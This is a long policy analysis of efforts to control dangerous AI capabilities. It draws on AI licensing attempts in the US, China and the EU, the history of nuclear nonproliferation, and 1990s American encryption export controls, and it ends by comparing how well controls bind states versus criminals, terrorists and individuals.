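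A more substantial objection is that compulsory testing might become a ban in practice. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Amodei's position ambiguous, because his statement praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. Amodei says that testing should settle whether an open model is too risky. Some models will fail a genuine test, but the statement doesn't cover what should happen to them. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, with China taking part, and thinks that may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China as well.

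American law would make a direct ban on Chinese models difficult. Stout (2026) explains in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that putting a Chinese company on the government's export blacklist would not stop an American from downloading its model, and that the president's emergency economic powers exempt "informational materials". Courts used that exemption to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout, who opposes such bans, thinks measures against services and transactions have a better chance in court. So the government might be able to stop an American cloud company from selling access to Kimi K3, but anyone with enough chips could still run a private copy.

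### China and the European Union

China does require something like a license. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In effect, a public chatbot needs approval before launch. Regulators had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, which shows that a government can run such a system at scale without stopping its industry.

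The accompanying technical requirements, from February 2024, oblige a provider to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and commercial violations. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable, and the provider must show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford cited by The Next Web, notes that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse.

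The approval requirement applies to services and largely does not apply to released weights. Article 2 limits the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China and excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. On a plain reading, a laboratory needs approval to run a public chatbot in Beijing but not to post the same model's weights for people abroad to download. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was the company's own decision.

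The European Union does not require developers to get approval for general-purpose models. Its AI Act requires them to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the weights and report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, which partly answers Newsom's objection to compute thresholds.

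The EU AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. It covers foreign companies that put models on the European market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model could only stop its official distribution in Europe.

### What the public wants

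Large majorities in polls support the principle behind licensing. In a January 2025 YouGov survey for the campaign group ControlAI, 87% of British adults supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. Gallup and SCSP found in 2025 that 80% of Americans would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

Public support depends heavily on how the poll question is worded. Three polls on SB 1047 by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that between 59% and 70% of Californians supported the bill. Polling by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favor and 46% against, after telling people that the bill would create a new agency and might fine small startups tens of millions of dollars. Few respondents in any of these polls are likely to have known the bill well. The results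 make it hard to blame public hostility for the failure of licensing, but they don't show that voters would accept a particular scheme once they heard about its costs.

### What was tried and what was not

| Measure | Government's power over a release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency, 2023 | Refuse or revoke a license | Congress never voted on it |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Sue the developer | Newsom vetoed it |
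| Export license for closed weights, 2025 | Refuse an export | Never enforced |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | None in advance | California's is in force; the others start in 2027 |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Refuse access to foreigners | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| White House review and Accord, 2026 | None | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Suspend deployment in an emergency | In committee in September |
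| Chinese measures, 2023 | Keep a public service from launching | In force |
| EU AI Act | Restrict or withdraw a model | Enforceable since August 2026 |

Only the June order imposed an American license requirement on a model, and it had neither a general trigger nor a test. The 2023 agency and the 2025 export license ended before anyone could see whether they worked. Their defeat shows how strong the opposition was, but not whether an agency could have examined a model competently and stopped a dangerous one. The section "Technical, political and self-inflicted reasons for failure" discusses whether to call that kind of failure self-inflicted.

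China's experience is better evidence that approval before launch can work, though only for services inside one country and for a test mostly about speech. No government covered here has required developers to pass a test for dangerous capabilities before publishing weights. The technical objection that a national agency can't enforce its rules on a foreign developer remains strong, even though it hasn't been tested. The objection is weaker for American open-weight developers such as Amazon, which Congress already has the power to regulate.

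Political resistance may not last. An Astral Codex Ten essay predicts that the industry's coalition will block restrictions on open weights until criminals use a model to do serious damage, and that governments will then panic and ban open weights. The essay argues that this delay is acceptable because the first disasters will be small. A license introduced then would cover only later models.

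## Nuclear nonproliferation

Controls on AI are only a few years old, too new to show what a leaky control achieves over decades. Governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Several countries got the bomb anyway, but far fewer than people expected.

At *The President's News Conference* of March 21, 1963, John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* counted nine in 2021: the original four (the United States, Russia, Britain and France), plus China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Dozens of other countries had the money and expertise to build a bomb but hadn't.

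The difference between 25 and nine doesn't measure what control achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, which gave him a reason to dwell on the worst outcome, and he may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb.

President Eisenhower considered the further spread of nuclear weapons inevitable, according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. He thought that hoping to keep American nuclear secrets was "sticking our heads in the sand." A committee that President Johnson set up to review nonproliferation policy began with the same doubt but concluded that the United States could stop the spread.

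Eisenhower was right that the secrets would get out. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that most of the early projects' scientific secrets came out long ago, although an American law of the 1940s had forbidden open discussion of even basic nuclear measurements. But a country that knows how a bomb works still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, specialized plants, so controls on these materials continued to work after the secrets were out.

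### The treaty, the inspectors and the suppliers

Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament. More than 190 countries have joined, and in the first 50 years only North Korea withdrew.

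The promise of disarmament has caused constant quarrels. According to Scheinman (2021), some governments see slow progress as bad faith, while others blame it on relations between the major powers. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that President Trump declined a Russian proposal to keep observing the central limits of the two countries' last arms treaty for another year, and that China is greatly expanding its arsenal.

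The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects members' nuclear facilities. At first its inspectors mostly checked that governments weren't diverting material from the sites they had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had built a large secret weapons program. The agency then committed to looking for undeclared sites and material as well, and in 1997 it approved a stronger inspection agreement. CSIS counted 133 countries that had accepted it. Inspectors still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

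A country that can't make nuclear equipment has to buy it, and sellers can refuse. One seller's refusal achieves little if the buyer can go to a less careful seller, as companies that distill AI models have done. According to an encyclopedia entry on the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)*, this is why supplier countries began coordinating their export policies in London in 1974.

### What got through

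Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. The United States tolerated some of these programs. Bell et al. (2023) list deals to keep the arsenals of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan "opaque", presumably so that other countries would feel less pressure to follow. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, and American diplomats helped persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the ones they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

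The best-known smuggler was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who learned about uranium enrichment while working in the Netherlands for the European consortium Urenco. Khan stole information for Pakistan's program and later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya bought a complete kit for an enrichment plant and received blueprints for a bomb. It gave up its program in 2003, and Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, reports that inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

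North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cheated, withdrew, and tested a weapon three years later, in 2006. That test largely fizzled, and the second, in 2009, also fell short, but later ones worked. CSIS points out that no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while under the treaty's inspections, though this is true of North Korea only because it withdrew first.

CSIS names five members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that secretly pursued weapons: Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq. One had succeeded by 2021, so leakage among known cheats was 20%. Hymans counts every serious project that began after 1970, inside or outside the treaty, and finds three successes in ten, with Iran's outcome still open. Both samples are tiny. They also omit governments that wanted a bomb but decided not to try, and including those would lower the leakage rate. Six countries had nuclear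 weapons when the treaty took effect, and nine had them about half a century later.

### Did the treaty reduce weapons programs?

A government with no interest in nuclear weapons loses little by promising not to build them. Treaty members might therefore have few weapons programs even if the treaty has never changed a government's decision about whether to build them.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why the treaty's effect is hard to test. The treaty restrains only governments that want weapons, and those governments have good reason to hide it. Some governments join with no wish for a bomb. Others want one but join under pressure from allies, and inspectors then get in their way. In other countries, new leaders want a bomb but inherit a promise that would be awkward to break.

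In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this problem. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances. They then paired members with similar nonmembers. In the matched sample, members had an estimated 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, more than four-fifths lower than the 6.65% chance for nonmembers.

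Matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe, so it can't adjust for a government's secret wish for the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. But they also reviewed 13 statistical studies of the treaty, and only six found less proliferation among members. The other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. So few countries have tried to build a bomb that reclassifying one or two can change a study's conclusion. The treaty probably did prevent some weapons programs, but the four-fifths figure is more likely to overstate its effect than understate it.

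### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

Most countries sanctioned over their nuclear weapons programs kept working on them. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that studying only these countries leaves out those deterred by the threat of sanctions. A government that depends on American trade or protection will consider sanctions before it starts a program, and may never start one. Those that go ahead are mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so sanctions fail against them.

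Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible, sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear weapons program that was already running, but they have deterred countries dependent on the United States from starting one. Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested this using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He reports that nearly a dozen countries began programs between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since.

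South Korea and Taiwan started nuclear weapons programs and later stopped them. In his dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller explains that a threat of sanctions can stop an existing program if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated how likely sanctions were.

American law is supposed to make the threat of sanctions automatic. Once there is reliable evidence of a violation, the president can't simply decline to apply the sanctions laws, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). But Congress can change those laws. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Congress let the president waive many of the sanctions for a year, and in 1999 it made that power indefinite, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000).

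The reviewers in the 2019 roundtable mostly accept that sanctions worked, and Fuhrmann reads Miller's book as implying that the world would have "far greater than nine" nuclear powers without them. Julia Macdonald objects that suppliers were tightening their export rules in the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that each superpower expected that if it let its friends have the bomb, the other would do the same, so the two cooperated to stop nearly everyone from getting it.

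Miller's argument about whom to count also applies to AI chips. Investigators can estimate how many chips smugglers took into China, but they have no list of the buyers who considered smuggling and decided against it.

### Why later projects took longer

Nuclear weapons projects begun since 1970 have failed more often and taken longer than earlier ones, even though knowledge of how to build bombs has spread. Hymans looked at all 17 projects in which a government clearly committed itself to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later projects succeeded, and those took about 17 years.

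Controls can't fully explain the slowdown, because it began at least 20 years before inspections and export rules became formidable in the 1990s. Hymans mainly blames bad management. The early projects gave scientists considerable independence, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Many later ones were run by dictators who bullied their experts. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law asked an Iraqi engineer how long it would take to get the first centrifuge working. The engineer thought it would take two years but said one, and was given 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test run. By contrast, China tested a bomb after nine years, despite poverty and turmoil, under a project leader who deferred to the scientists.

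Hymans supports the explanation with detailed histories of a few countries, but concedes that the quality of management is hard to measure. Hindsight also makes it easy to call a failed project badly run. Experts disagree even about Iraq. CSIS cites judgments that Iraq had about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1991 and might have been less than a year from a test. Much of that uranium was probably reactor fuel that Iraq had bought legally from abroad, and Hymans says Iraq was failing to turn it into a bomb.

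Both explanations can be partly right. Iraq came to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers, and supplier controls do the most harm to a country that can't make its own parts.

### What it cost

Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists military confrontation among the harms of nuclear nonproliferation. The largest example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) says that the United States overthrew Saddam largely because it mistakenly believed his weapons programs were still active. UN inspectors had found no evidence of active programs. The war killed well over 100,000 people, so any account of what nonproliferation has achieved has to include it, even though better use of the inspectors' findings might have prevented it.

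Force has also backfired. Hymans argues that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, often remembered as a success, turned Saddam's vague intentions into a dedicated weapons project. Right after the attack, Saddam released his best nuclear scientist from house arrest to run the project. In June 2025 Israel and the United States struck Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow.

Countries that cooperated didn't always benefit. Iraq remained under crippling sanctions after dismantling its weapons programs in the 1990s. Libya's Muammar Qaddafi gave up his in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow him. In 2018 the Trump administration left the nuclear deal with Iran and restored sanctions, although the evidence showed Iran was complying. Miller warns that sanctions lose their power to deter if governments expect punishment whatever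 they do.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get, and according to the commentary, AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but people already smuggle them, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own.

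Chips are easier to control than that suggests. Uranium ore is fairly common, but most countries lack the means to enrich it, just as only a few firms can turn sand into advanced chips. China has remained short of computing power despite a great deal of smuggling (see "American export controls on AI chips"), much as the number of nuclear powers stayed low despite A. Q. Khan's smuggling network.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once a model is finished. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree that both technologies begin with scarce physical inputs. But intelligence agencies can notice a shipment of reactors or centrifuges, and a country that sells a bomb has one fewer, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights still has the model. Private companies also build most notable AI models. By Klyman and Piliero's count, they built 51 in 2023, and governments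 built two.

Bad management would also be less of a barrier to the spread of dangerous AI than it was to the spread of nuclear weapons. The equipment in Libya's crates was useless without engineers who could assemble it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs only suitable hardware and a little technical skill to run it, and the model works as well for a badly run organization as for a well-run one. Some harmful uses would still require laboratory skill.

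Nuclear power is also easier to inspect than AI, because an ordinary power station doesn't need bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely roughly on this distinction. AI has no similar dividing line, since a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent.

The biggest difference is that the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. In a thought experiment, Toner imagines that the uranium requirement keeps shrinking too. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one weapon. If that amount fell sixfold each year, as compute does in Ho and colleagues' central estimate, it would be about 4 kilograms after one year, 120 grams after three and 3 grams after five. Inspectors can track kilograms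 in a few dozen plants, but they could not track 3 grams anywhere in the world. Because the amount has never fallen like that, the same basic inspection system could last for half a century. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly note that governments did not have to rebuild it every few years.

AI Frontiers' commentary adds that even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI depends on how good it is. This is mostly right for competition between states, and it favors control because a rival stuck with last year's models is at a real disadvantage. But misuse requires only a fixed level of capability, so an old model, like an old nuclear weapon, can remain dangerous.

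The nuclear record is still strong evidence that an imperfect control can be worth having. Major states stayed outside the regime, a smuggling network operated, and one member cheated and left, yet the number of nuclear powers grew by only three in about 50 years. The number of organizations able to train frontier models could also grow slowly, for as long as training requires tens of thousands of chips that few companies can make. For a fixed level of capability, however, this physical bottleneck erodes within a few years, and the nuclear case gives no reason to expect control to last much longer than that.

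## American controls on encryption

Nuclear controls have lasted partly because bomb fuel comes from large plants that inspectors can watch. But anyone with a computer and a good textbook can write encryption software, and American controls on it collapsed in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret number, called a key, can read it. It protects card payments, medical records and private conversations, but it also hides the plans of spies and criminals.

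### From munition to free download

In 1954 the United States added encryption to its Munitions List, which covers military goods that need an export license. Hardly anyone outside governments used it then. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), cryptography was largely the business of the NSA until the 1970s, and the most advanced techniques were classified.

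By then banks needed encryption for wire transfers, and academics had begun to invent new methods. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a tapped line. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key so that only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it. British government researchers had found much the same methods a few years earlier but kept them secret.

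At first this made little difference to most people, because their computers were too slow to run RSA comfortably. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary computer owners strong encryption for their email. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

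Meanwhile the Clinton administration tried to offer strong encryption that the government could still unlock. Its Clipper chip, announced in 1993, was meant for telephones. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could request both halves. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that a user could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. The chip used a code with only 65,536 possible values to check the data that investigators needed, so a computer could try forged data until some passed. Few private customers wanted the chip, and foreign buyers had no reason to prefer a phone that the U.S. government could unlock.

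### Keys short enough to break

American companies could still export encryption if they made it weak. Under a 1992 deal between the NSA and the software industry, programs with 40-bit keys got a quick review and were easy to export. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a slightly longer key can take much longer to break. The times below assume a computer that tries a billion keys a second.

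| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | When companies could export it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | From 1992 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years | From 1996 with a promise to add a way in for the government; from 1999 without one |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years | From 2000 for most commercial products, after a review |

RSA keys have to be longer than symmetric keys because an attacker can break one by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every key. The export limit for RSA was 512 bits, while strong products typically used 1,024. Netscape therefore published an American edition of its browser with full-length keys and an international edition with short ones. Getting the American edition was enough trouble that most people in the United States used the weaker international one.

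The government loosened the rules in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export rules. Banks, and later insurers, health care companies and online merchants, got permission to use stronger encryption abroad. In January 2000 the department allowed the export of most commercial encryption, whatever its strength, and of published source code.

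### The lawsuit over Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, common tools that turn data of any length into a short fingerprint. Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption system, and Bernstein wrote it partly to show that the distinction was absurd. Its source code, the text that programmers write and read, filled fewer than four printed pages.

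The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a license to publish the code, a plain-English version of it and the academic paper about it. Bernstein sued in 1995, and the department then dropped the license requirement for the paper.

The rules also treated printed code differently from the same code in a file. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, learned that he could freely export a printed textbook chapter that contained encryption code, but might need a license to send the chapter as a file. Putting encryption code on a website where foreigners could read it counted as exporting it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of PGP's source code and rebuilt the program from them.

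In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that the license requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on scientific expression. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. They could avoid the 90-day deadline by referring an application to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The dissenting judge argued that most people want encryption code to encrypt things and that few ever read it.

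This ruling did less to end the controls than people often suppose. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew the opinion that September for a larger panel to rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. Junger won an appeal in April 2000, also after the rules had changed. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) holds that the First Amendment protects source code but that national security can outweigh that protection. Neither case produced a binding appeals ruling that struck down the controls, though the risk of losing may have encouraged the government to relax them.

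### Why the controls collapsed

By the early 1990s the government had no practical way to keep strong encryption from a determined person. The methods had been published in papers, a home computer could run them, and the programs were short enough to print in a book or send by email. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Attack of the week* (2015) that foreigners could easily get past the location check for Netscape's American edition.

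Foreign companies also sold encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that its development was spreading to more countries despite the American rules. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) reports that the 1999 survey covered 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. A count of products doesn't show how good they were or how many people used them. But American companies took the competition seriously enough to move work abroad. Green recalls that RSA Security hired foreign developers because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it.

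These facts don't fully explain why the government gave up on weakening mass-market software. A few American companies supplied much of the world's encryption, and officials argued in the late 1990s that this made the controls effective. Their argument had some merit, since most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser.

Commercial demand better explains that part of the retreat. Banks and shops couldn't do business safely over the web with keys a hobbyist might break, and the government exempted them before everyone else. Software companies were also losing foreign sales. The courts made the controls harder to defend, but businesses would probably have forced a change anyway.

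### How long the controls held

The controls kept strong encryption from ordinary web users for about five years. Secure web connections became common after Netscape introduced them in about 1995, and companies could export full-strength browsers from January 2000. The delay may have been a little longer, because many people kept their old browsers after the rules changed.

After 1991, people who looked for strong encryption could get it almost immediately, because PGP was free. PGP was released 14 years after RSA was invented, and slow computers caused at least as much of that delay as export rules did. Even after 2000, when strong encryption was legal, few people encrypted their email, mostly because doing so was a nuisance.

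The controls therefore kept strong encryption from shoppers for much longer than from criminals. They may still have helped the NSA, since many foreign officials and businesspeople used whatever encryption came with their software. How much the NSA learned from their messages is secret.

The National Research Council concluded from talks with senior officials that one of the two main purposes of the export rules was to delay the spread of strong encryption. The government had not counted on controlling it permanently. The council nevertheless recommended that the government promote encryption, because so many people and businesses needed it. Gillogly (1996) posted to a mailing list what appears to be a statement by the council's committee, according to which the existing policy "can at most delay encryption's spread". The policy did cause some delay, but mainly for people whom the government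 had no reason to stop.

### The flaws that weak keys left behind

The weakened versions continued to cause trouble long after the export rules changed. In the 1990s, a browser and a website might support different strengths of encryption, so the designers of SSL, the system that secures web connections, had the two agree on a strength when they connected. Many websites still accepted the export-grade option in 2015, although modern browsers no longer requested it.

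In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploits that leftover option. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as the Wi-Fi in a café, intercepts the browser's opening message and changes it to request export-grade RSA. The website replies with a 512-bit key. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted this key even though they hadn't asked for it. The attacker factors the key and can then read or alter everything sent between the browser and the website.

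Factoring a 512-bit key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. Many websites kept using the same export key until the server restarted, so an attacker could break the key once and then use it to break into live connections from many visitors.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on the website of the NSA, which had wanted the weak keys. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports that when the researchers announced the flaw, 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, as were 9.6% of secure sites among the million most popular. Large hosting companies soon began switching off the old option, and the 36.7% fell to 6.5%.

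A second attack, Logjam, followed two months later. It used weakened versions of Diffie and Hellman's method and exploited a flaw in the design of the connection system, so even a browser without bugs was at risk. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) report in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that most vulnerable websites used one of two 512-bit primes. After a week of calculations for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. About 8.4% of secure sites in the top million were vulnerable. Adrian later told Threatpost that around 1% of servers still supported the weak option.

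It is unclear how often criminals or spies used either flaw. Programmers and website owners share the blame, because they could have removed the export option 15 years earlier, but the option existed only because the government had required it. Adrian and colleagues note that the short keys were meant to be breakable only by the NSA, and that two decades of faster computers and better methods allowed many others to break them. This control was intended to help American intelligence, but it made Americans easier to attack, including those who used modern browsers.

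### How far the comparison with AI holds

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the encryption controls as a reason not to make restrictions the first response to a new technology. Governments feared that encryption would help criminals, but it became the basis of online banking and commerce. The example applies well to technologies that mainly protect their users.

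The same history would look very different if the software had broken encryption instead. Suppose PGP had let anyone read other people's email, and volunteers had carried its code abroad in a book. Few people would now celebrate the failure to contain it. The government recognized this difference when it relaxed its rules. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002), from the Commerce Department, states that companies still needed licenses to export specialized code-breaking tools. (The attacks on encryption that AI companies withheld in 2026 are closer to those tools than to PGP.)

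Some of the pressure that ended the encryption controls came from encryption's usefulness. A code-breaking program would have been as easy to copy as PGP, but banks wouldn't have lobbied for its export, and civil liberties groups would have had less reason to support it. AI has similar commercial support because the model that helps a criminal write an exploit also helps a company fix its software. A government that tried to restrict AI would face many of the same opponents, even where the danger was greater.

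The lesson of export-grade encryption is harder to apply to AI. Nvidia's H20 was also a product weakened for a foreign market, but selling slower chips to China didn't slow down chips elsewhere. Export-grade encryption made even strong programs less secure because they had to communicate with weak ones. A closer parallel is a restriction that takes a good model away from the people defending hospitals or banks, as the American government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did for a time.

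American courts might also give model weights less protection than source code. The Ninth Circuit panel relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and it left open whether object code, the version a computer runs, is speech. Weights are more like object code, since people can't exchange ideas by reading billions of numbers. A paper about how to train a model would have a stronger claim to protection. Even for source code, the panel objected mainly to how officials granted licenses. An AI licensing law with a clear test, a firm deadline and a right of appeal would avoid several of those objections.

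The biggest technical difference between encryption and AI is the hardware they need. A foreign programmer could read a paper about RSA and write a working version on a home computer, while training a model like DeepSeek-R1 takes thousands of specialized chips. Even running R1 takes more memory than eight H100s have, at one byte for each of its 671 billion parameters. Controls on chips can therefore slow people who already have the weights, whereas no rule about computers could have slowed PGP users in 1991.

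That advantage shrinks as models that can run on a single gaming graphics card improve. If one of them gained a dangerous skill and its developer published the weights, stopping people from using the model would be almost as hard as stopping them from using PGP.

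## Keeping capabilities from states and from non-state actors

American encryption controls delayed online shoppers for about five years but barely delayed criminals. AI controls also work better against some groups than others, so it may be impossible to keep AI from a ransomware gang but possible to keep it from North Korea.

### What each actor needs

To do harm with AI, an attacker needs a model's weights or an account with somebody who has them. The attacker also needs enough compute to run the model, the skill to act on its answers and, for a physical weapon, materials.

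| Actor | Model | Compute | Skill and materials | What binds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major power | Trains its own | Tens of thousands of chips to reach the frontier | Has both | Chip controls, which slow it; fear of retaliation |
| Smaller state | Downloads open weights or steals closed ones | Can run models, but rarely train a leading one | Has laboratories, may lack specialists | Chip controls; sanctions; fear of retaliation |
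| Organized crime | Downloads open weights or opens accounts under false names | Rents or buys servers | Has or hires hackers; hacking needs no materials | Withheld weights, for some months; police |
| Terrorist group | Same as organized crime | A server or two | Usually lacks laboratory skill; must buy DNA and equipment | Withheld weights; DNA-order screening; police |
| Lone individual | Uses an ordinary account or a download | A gaming card or a rented server | Anything from none to a trained scientist's | Account bans; withheld weights; DNA-order screening |

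Some entries in the last column, such as DNA-order screening, work the same way whether or not the attacker used an AI model, so they aren't controls on AI.

In August 2026 RAND published a study of AI-assisted biological attacks at least about ten times as bad as COVID-19. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND sorted attackers into six profiles and found that the attackers hardest to block tend to be easier to deter. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training but mostly won't stop a state. A state, however, has to worry about retaliation. Ideologically driven groups are easier to disrupt than states but much harder to deter.

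CNAS (2024) judged that states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Failing to keep a biological capability from a major power may therefore be less dangerous than it sounds. Governments have fewer reservations about hacking, which they can aim more precisely and deny more easily.

### Why chip controls miss someone with eight chips

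Chip controls can slow a state even if some shipments get through, because a frontier program needs so many chips. Suppose a country wants 100,000 chips and controls stop 99% of them. The remaining 1,000 are too few to train a leading model, but they could equip 125 groups with eight chips each.

A group with eight chips couldn't train a leading model. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 chips in 55 days, and the same run would take more than 38 years on eight. But the group doesn't need to train anything if somebody has published a model that is good enough.

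Running a published model takes far less hardware. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 is slightly too big for eight H100s, but people who run models themselves often compress each parameter to half a byte, which loses some accuracy. R1 then needs about 336 gigabytes of memory, and eight H100s have 640. Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, which is larger at roughly 3 trillion parameters, would need about 19 H100s for the compressed weights alone, but a group without that many could rent them.

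American export controls aren't designed to stop such a group, and someone in the United States or Europe can buy eight chips. Having chips check their location wouldn't help, since they would be where their owner said they were. Toner is pessimistic about using such features against terrorists, but thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China, which would cover very large clusters.

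### Accounts and DNA orders

The developer of a closed model can see what its customers ask for. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of worrying biological research. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) says the users hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) says the users were scientists and that Anthropic blocked the chats though no law required it to. These cases show that monitoring catches some people, but we can't tell from them how many it misses.

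An account ban is a serious obstacle for someone with one identity and one credit card, but only a nuisance for an organization that can create thousands of accounts, as the resellers who serve Chinese customers do. A government can also avoid bans by running a model on its own computers, where no American company can see what it asks.

DNA-order screening similarly constrains individuals more than states. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. Most individuals would have to order that molecule from a company, which can refuse. A state can make its own, and benchtop machines increasingly let smaller laboratories do so too.

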